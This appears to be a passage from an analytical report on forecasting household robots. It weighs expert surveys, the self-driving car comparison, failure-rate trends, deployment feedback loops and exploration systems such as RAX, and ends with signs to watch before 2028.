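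These three results fit the earlier evidence that robots learn to walk in simulation more easily than to handle objects. The respondents had ranked laundry as the easiest of the three and running as the hardest, but the results for the fastest running and folding robots were the reverse. Three milestones are too few to judge the researchers' general accuracy, but the reversal is a reason to be cautious about treating AI expertise as robotics expertise.

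### How the wording changes the answer

The surveys ask for quick guesses. AI Impacts told respondents to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* that the whole questionnaire would take about 15 minutes. According to AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, half of respondents are given years and estimate the probability that a milestone will be reached by each one, while the other half are given probabilities and estimate the year by which the milestone is that likely to be reached. Both versions would produce the same answers if people had firm beliefs about the dates.

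The answers to two questions about human work differed much more. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable only by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job, and the technology can't easily explain a 69-year gap. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. AI Impacts therefore suggests giving a range, in which respondents saw about a 20% chance of full automation of tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

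The way people express a probability can matter even more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes a survey about human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, and their median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. The effect is probably strongest for very unlikely events, so it should change a household-robot forecast much less.

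Even with clear wording, one outcome can't show whether a forecaster is good. Forecasters are *calibrated* if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, which takes many forecasts to check. Calibration is harder to check for robot milestones because they tend to arrive together. A model that learns to handle cloth well might fold laundry, make beds and pack suitcases within the same year. Correctly predicting all three should count as one success, because they all depended on the same improvement in handling cloth.

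### Will household robots take as long as self-driving cars?

Patel raised the most familiar objection with Levine. Google started its self-driving project in 2009 and soon had impressive demonstrations, but most cars still have drivers. A robot that looks ready in five years might likewise need another ten.

Levine replied that 2025 was a better starting point than 2009 because machine perception now works much better in new surroundings. He added that a robot can often make a mistake, correct it and learn from it. Parents let a child wash dishes without standing by to intervene, but they wouldn't let a teenager learn to drive that way. He also argued that models trained on web data have some common sense, such as knowing what might happen on a wet floor, so they needn't learn every danger from experience. He still considered household work much harder than driving in some ways.

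The point about mistakes has held up best. It explains how robots could start folding customers' laundry while they still needed help several times a shift. According to journalist Timothy B. Lee, Waymo's software already handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago but was still years from wide use. A 1% error rate is too high for a car to drive without a human, but a laundry robot can be profitable even if it spoils 1% of the shirts.

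But this helps robots start work more than it helps them finish Levine's task. A robot that runs a home for six months will encounter hot pans, medicines and children, and one mistake with them can be as serious as a car crash. Web knowledge also doesn't always affect how a robot moves. The fine-tuned model, for example, usually ignored the word "don't". Tesla's cars have had years to learn under their owners' supervision, yet Brooks wrote in July 2026 that the company's taxis still had a human driver on board or in a car close behind.

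Waymo's experience also shows a risk of relying on remote help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, its taxis came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sent a surge of requests for human confirmation. The replies came too slowly, and stationary cars added to the congestion. Laundry robots that share a remote operator could have the same problem if a delivery of unusual towels made many of them ask for help at once.

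In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks gives a rough timetable for developing and deploying new technology. In 1987 he first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway. He rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012, and by August 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. He thinks new hardware usually takes more than 20 years to go from a solid product to mass use. When a reader suggested that AI was shortening these cycles, he called this the "this time is different" mistake.

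Whether that applies to robots depends on which stage in the development of self-driving cars they match. If robots today are where self-driving cars were in 2012, the same 14-year gap would put a limited service in a few cities at around 2040. Robots doing paid work with remote backup are closer to where Waymo has been recently, but Figure's 56% success rate in new homes is far below what Waymo's cars could do a decade ago. The comparison is a good reason to expect a long delay between the first robot that can do the chores and robots in most homes, but it is a weaker guide to when that first robot will appear.

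### When could robots maintain the economy that makes them?

In the conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and Lee forecast when AI systems, with their factories, mines and robots, could keep running and growing if every human died. This is a far more demanding goal than a household robot. Cotra's forecast is "More likely than not within 10 years". Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never happening.

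Cotra's forecast could also come true without robots like today's, because she thinks a superintelligent AI might direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines. When it comes to robots, she and Lee disagree mainly about what is holding humanoids back. She suspects their "brains" more than their bodies. The RoboDojo tests support her view, since people using the same robot arms succeeded every time, while the learned policies mostly failed.

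Lee is more worried about cost, batteries and repairs, which such a short test can't measure. Around 2020 he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots were delivering lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later Starship is much larger, but its robots aren't everywhere, and he can't say exactly why. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or more affordable robots. He also thinks factories will often prefer a simple machine that does 99% of a job, with a person doing the rest.

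Cotra and Lee largely agree about what would change their minds. Both would watch the number and quality of humanoids, and Lee would look especially at the cost of buying and repairing them. He says even robots with poor hands could do most tasks if they were cheap and reliable, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. Neither sells robots, but Cotra's interest comes from studying the danger of an AI takeover, which may lead her to pay more attention to fast scenarios. Lee has spent years reporting on robots that arrived late.

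### Did everyone expect too little?

Recent forecasts about AI in general have tended to be too slow. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the public. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

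Todd's main examples are maths, programming, the length of software tasks, company revenue and the use of AI at work, none of which requires a robot. Expert panels often leave out physical work too. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, but its definition covers only "primarily non-physical" occupations. Todd had publicly argued that such AI could arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in finding that the sceptics were wrong, although he also counts his own misses. Short-range forecasts have also done better than his headline suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%, but the forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too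 low.

Progress in general AI doesn't carry over evenly to physical tasks. *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026) tested four leading general-purpose models on 500 robot tasks in simulation. The two best averaged 81%, compared with 52% for the two slightly weaker ones. The better models scored 35 to 38 percentage points higher than the weaker ones on assembly, tool use and moving objects, but only three points higher on cloth. All four failed to fold a towel in half. Specialised robot models fold towels far better, but anyone who had used the general trend to predict how well these models would do laundry would have been too optimistic.

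At least one forecast about physical tasks was clearly too pessimistic. When Benjie Holson published his household tests in September 2025, he thought home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American. Robots completed most of his tasks within months, but they still failed about half the time. His estimate for home robots could therefore still be right, even if he underestimated how soon robots would be able to demonstrate the tasks.

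Todd suggests assuming that whatever AI company leaders expect in six months will take six to 18 months. The same correction would stretch Levine's five years to between five and 15, so the household robot would arrive between 2030 and 2040. This is close to the middle half of the Metaculus forecast. But the correction is based on software, which, unlike robots, a company can deliver to millions of people on the day it works.

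## What would a few more years of research change?

If failure rates halve every six to twelve months, a robot that now fails 44% of its chores in unfamiliar homes will fail 1% of them between 2029 and 2032, and 0.1% between 2031 and 2035. Average progress in simulation roughly fits that pace, but nobody has measured the rate of progress in real homes. The estimate covers only chores that people have taught the robot. It is harder to predict when robots will explore safely, judge their own work and learn for months without forgetting, because progress on those problems has followed no clear trend.

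### How much faster robots learn one skill

In 2018, Google's grasping robots spent about 800 robot-hours learning one skill. Hausman and Chebotar wrote in *Multi-Task Robotic Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2021) that a single task could take thousands. By 2026, the robots in Dong and colleagues' experiments needed an average of 19.1 minutes of practice per task. That is about 1/2,500 of the 2018 figure, a halving roughly every eight months.

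But the skills are very different. The Google robots learned to pick up unfamiliar objects of many shapes, starting from a crude script. The closest task in the 2026 work was lifting a cube. It took 14 minutes of practice, but the pretrained model had already succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts after demonstrations. Humanoid's tote-lifting robot also started from a trained model, but it practised for about four days. That is about an eighth of 800 hours, so practice time halved only every two and a half years.

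Halving the 19 minutes again would save less than ten minutes per task, probably less than it takes to set up the cameras and record the demonstrations. Cutting the failure rate in new places would matter much more.

### From 44% failure to 0.1%

Figure's Helix 2.5 failed 44% of its chores in 30 unfamiliar homes. The number of halvings needed from there is

log₂(44 / 1) ≈ 5.5 to reach 1%

log₂(44 / 0.1) ≈ 8.8 to reach 0.1%

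One test can't show a trend, so the best evidence about pace comes from simulation. In *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026) combined about 395,000 trials of 44 policies on four benchmarks. They rated policies and tasks on one scale, similar to chess ratings, so they could compare policies that had never been run on the same test. They measured progress by the *odds* of success, meaning successes divided by failures. Doubling the odds raises a success rate from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%. When failures are rare, it cuts the failure rate almost exactly in half. Going from 56% success to 99% takes 6.3 doublings, and going from 56% to 99.9% takes 9.6.

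| Assumed pace | Time to 1% failure | Time to 0.1% failure |
|---|---|---|
| Failures halve every six months | 2.7 years | 4.4 years |
| Failures halve every year | 5.5 years | 8.8 years |
| Odds double every 8.5 months (average policy, 2022–2026) | 4.4 years | 6.8 years |
| Odds double every 21 months (best policy before June 2026) | 11 years | 17 years |
| Odds double every 2 months (best policy since June 2026) | 1 year | 1.6 years |

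The average policy's pace falls between the two assumed halving times. The recent acceleration also shows in ordinary scores. On one benchmark with randomised scenes, the best score stayed at 46% for more than a year, then rose to 76% between August and October 2026. But the fastest pace is based on only a few months of results, and these policies had usually trained on demonstrations from the benchmark itself. Homes also vary a great deal, and randomising the scene on the same benchmark cut a score from 50% to about 8%.

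Scores on real robots are rising quickly, but the trend is hard to extrapolate. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose AI models control two real robot arms on six tasks. Between July and October, the best average score doubled every 54 days. The score is now about 48%, so it can double only once more, and it includes credit for partly finished tasks. On most of the tasks, the models still rarely finished within the limit of 40 actions.

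Failures can halve much faster at a single workplace. Humanoid's tote robot halved its failures more than four times in about four days. The hard part is getting such gains to carry over to homes where the robot has never practised, which is why so many companies want robots to learn on the job.

### The deployment feedback loop

The loop works like this:

1. Robots do paid work with the current policy and record what they see and do.
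2. A supervisor steps in when a robot gets stuck, either by driving it or by telling it what to do.
3. The software records a rescue as a failure and an unaided finish as a success, so ordinary work produces rewards.
4. RL makes the successful behaviour more common. The recordings also help to train the next general model.
5. The company runs the new version alongside the old one, and sends it to every robot if it does better.
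6. The robots need rescuing less often, so each supervisor can look after more of them. The service gets cheaper, more customers buy it, and more robots collect data.

Humanoid already runs the training part in its own facilities and plans to run it at customers' sites. Sergey Levine expects the robots to take on broader jobs as the loop repeats, so that a robot that starts by making coffee might end up running the coffee shop. Patel objected that language models already have huge numbers of users, yet this hasn't obviously taught them every job. Levine replied that developers do use such feedback, though not automatically, and that mistakes are easier to see in physical work. Anyone can see a badly folded T-shirt, while a person who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. This argument is good for laundry but weaker for washing dishes, because a pan can look clean when it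 isn't.

Google tried an early version of the loop with 23 robots that sorted waste in its offices over two years and learned partly from that work (*Robotic deep RL at scale*, 2023). This shows that RL can continue outside the laboratory, but the robots had only one job. No one knows how fast such a loop would improve a general robot. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that existing scaling laws mostly describe training before deployment or extra computation during one attempt, and don't cover a robot that keeps learning new skills as it works.

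#### Too few failures to learn from

A robot that rarely fails gives RL few failures to learn from. Suppose 100 robots each do 20 chores a day. At a 44% failure rate, they fail 880 times a day, but at 0.1% they fail only twice. If there are 50 equally common causes of failure, each one appears about once every 25 days at the lower rate.

To keep seeing 880 failures a day, the company would have to double its fleet every time the failure rate halved, ending with 44,000 robots. China shipped about that many humanoids in the first half of 2026, so factories could probably build such a fleet. But if the failure rate halves every six months, the fleet has to quadruple every year, and the company has to find customers for all those robots while they still make mistakes.

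#### Missed mistakes and weak transfer

Using rescues as rewards takes little extra work, but a supervisor watching 30 robots will miss some mistakes, and the software will count those as successes. A cautious supervisor may also step in when a robot was about to recover. Missed mistakes will probably become a bigger problem as robots improve, because each supervisor will then watch more robots.

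The loop also depends on lessons from one home helping in others. At a 1% failure rate, a robot in one home fails once every five days, so it would need 500 days to collect 100 examples of failure. If lessons transfer, robots in 10,000 homes would together collect 2,000 examples a day. Lessons will probably transfer only partly between homes, as they did between Humanoid's bottles, cans and soft bags.

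### Is there a scaling law for exploration?

*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RAX. In October 2026, 机器之心 announced the work as a scaling law for robot exploration from Harvard, Berkeley and NVIDIA, in *机器人的o1时刻来了！哈佛、伯克利、英伟达推出探索Scaling Law，五大基准平均领先37.4个点*.

RAX gives a general-purpose AI model a robot to control, depth cameras, and a fixed number of practice attempts. The model tries the task, works out what went wrong, and writes and revises a control program. In most of the tests, the finished program then runs in new scenes without the model. The model's parameters never change, and everything it learns goes into programs and notes. This is learning by trial and error, but it isn't end to end and doesn't train a policy network as RL normally does.

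These are the success rates in simulation, with partial credit in the last two rows:

| Practice attempts | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven tasks with multi-fingered hands | 31.9% | 44.8% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 96.7% | – |
| Seven tasks with a humanoid | 52.1% | 62.4% | 65.5% | 71.2% | 80.7% | – |
| Making toast, randomised scenes | – | – | – | 2.5% | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| Hanging mugs, randomised scenes | – | – | – | 36.9% | 33.3% | 39.2% |

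With the multi-fingered hands, failures fell from 68.1% to 3.3% as practice increased sixteenfold, or slightly more than one halving per doubling of practice. On the humanoid tasks, the same increase produced only 1.3 halvings in total, and extra practice barely helped with the mugs. Some tasks got worse. On a two-handed assembly task, the success rate fell from 96% with 16 attempts to 72% with 32. Huang and colleagues don't fit a formula to these results. More practice usually helps, but the trend can't be used to predict how much practice a new chore needs, so "scaling law" is too strong a name for it.

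RAX is still impressive, averaging 78.3% on seven RoboDojo tasks, compared with 24.9% for the best learned policy on the leaderboard. It had some advantages, including access to the scoring rules and a picture of the finished task. In a smaller comparison on randomised tasks, removing depth cut the average score from 31.1% to 13.8%.

RAX learned five tasks on a real arm without demonstrations, including fitting pegs with 0.1 millimetres of clearance. 机器之心 reports that learning took less than two hours. The model spent 72 minutes computing during its first success at putting a banana in an air fryer, but the finished program needed 18 seconds, which avoids most of the delay of direct control. People still had to reset the scene, and the real-robot tests were too small to show high reliability.

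### Could AI speed up robotics research itself?

AI agents can also run the experiments. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier system, ENPIRE, in which agents reset the scene, collect attempts and train policies on a fleet of two-armed robots. The agents made discoveries faster when they had more robots.

Other agents improve programs by revising them repeatedly. In *PyRUA-REAL* (2026), revisions raised a real robot's success rate on one task from 88.7% to 98.7%. On another task, success rose from 50% to 100%, then fell in later versions before returning to 100%. *ReSkill* (2026) reports that an agent raised average success on ten tasks from 30.0% to 86.2%. Some tasks needed three to seven versions, while the harder ones needed 25 to 69. The agent developed and scored its programs on the same fixed layouts, so success in new layouts could be lower.

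These setbacks show why someone has to test each revision, and testing is much harder to speed up than programming. Showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At one minute each, they would take one robot 50 hours, however quickly the AI wrote the program. A hundred robots could finish in half an hour, so AI researchers would be most useful to companies that already have large fleets and automatic resets.

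### Video, computing power and simulators

Training on human video should keep widening the range of places and objects that robots can handle, though the scaling curves for imitation suggest that each further improvement will need much more video than the last. Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing for its Helix models, according to Tencent Technology (腾讯科技).

More computing power has a fairly predictable effect on some models. *RoboJEPA* (2026) fitted a curve to the errors of world models with up to two billion parameters, and the curve closely predicted the errors of models with four and eight billion. RL is harder to forecast because the policy's behaviour changes the data it learns from. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that progress in one simulated environment, Craftax, did not follow a single simple law throughout training, and argues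 that no such law holds for every environment. This is a reason to be cautious about Humanoid's claim that more robot time alone will bring full reliability.

Better simulators would make it cheaper for robots to practice, at least on problems engineers already know about. Humanoid expects robots to learn faster by training in simulation and on real hardware at the same time, and its software can already combine attempts from both.

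### Which problems may need new ideas?

If current trends continue, robots should fail less often on familiar chores, work faster and get better at longer sequences of steps. The best policy in Yang and colleagues' comparison already scores at least half on six of RoboDojo's eight long tasks, but it scores below half on seven of the eight open-ended tasks. General AI models do better on the open-ended tasks than their overall scores would predict, so progress in general AI may improve performance on them even without new robotics methods.

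Levine told Patel that the remaining problems don't need profoundly different ideas, but that combining known ideas correctly can be just as hard. His view is more convincing for some problems than for others.

**Exploration.** RAX can reason about what to try instead of relying on random noise. For example, it worked out the height of a transparent board by touching it with closed fingers. But it pushed a mobile robot into a cabinet and drove an arm into a camera before writing rules to prevent a repeat. A robot can't learn through collisions like these around a child or a hot pan, and we can't predict from existing trends how soon one could explore safely in a home.

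**Automatic rewards.** In one ReSkill task, 24 of the last 26 failures passed the agent's own checks. Dong and colleagues' success detectors were more than 95% accurate, which is good enough for early training but far too inaccurate for catching the last few failures. If a detector is wrong 5% of the time and a robot succeeds in 999 of 1,000 attempts, the detector will flag about 51 failures, only one of them real. Better vision models may fix some of these errors, but many results, such as whether food is cooked through, don't show on camera.

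**Memory over long tasks.** RAX learned a block-swapping task that requires memory, and its success rate rose from 34% with four attempts to 100% with 16. That task is very short compared with running a home for six months. A robot could keep written notes of facts such as the owner's nut allergy, but it is less clear how it should decide which of the thousands of things it sees each day will matter later.

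**Learning without forgetting.** RAX stores each skill as a separate program, so learning to stack cups can't overwrite its method for moving a chair. In a single neural network, learning a new skill can overwrite an old one. Humanoid's robots kept some abilities they hadn't practised, but the training lasted only a few days. Companies can also retrain a model on all its old and new data together, so solving this problem may need more computing power rather than a new idea.

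### Signs to watch before the end of 2028

| What to watch | Would favour the faster view | Would favour the slower view |
|---|---|---|
| A repeat of Figure's test in new homes in September 2028 | Failure near 3% | Failure above 11% |
| RoboDojo's simulated tasks | Best policy reaches 50% on nine tasks in ten by January 2028 | Progress stalls well short of that |
| The same tasks on real robots | Scores rise along with simulated ones | Real scores lag further behind |
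| A working fleet moved to new customers | Few rescues from the first week | Each site needs its own long training |
| RAX-style practice on real robots | Failures keep falling after dozens of attempts | Success levels off, as with the mugs |

The first row follows from the halving calculation, in which 44% would fall over two years to 2.75% if it halved every six months, or to 11% if it halved every year. Yang and colleagues expect the best policy to reach the RoboDojo target around September 2027, with a likely range of April 2027 to January 2028. Reaching it would show that the recent pace had lasted, but a robot that succeeds half the time is still far from useful in a home.

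The home test would be the most informative if Figure keeps the same chores and all-or-nothing scoring, and allows no help from people. Figure could also add a chore that nobody has taught the robot, such as unloading a dishwasher. A low failure rate on towels, toys and beds would show that robots can use a learned skill in a new home. Success with the dishwasher would be much stronger evidence that they are becoming general-purpose.
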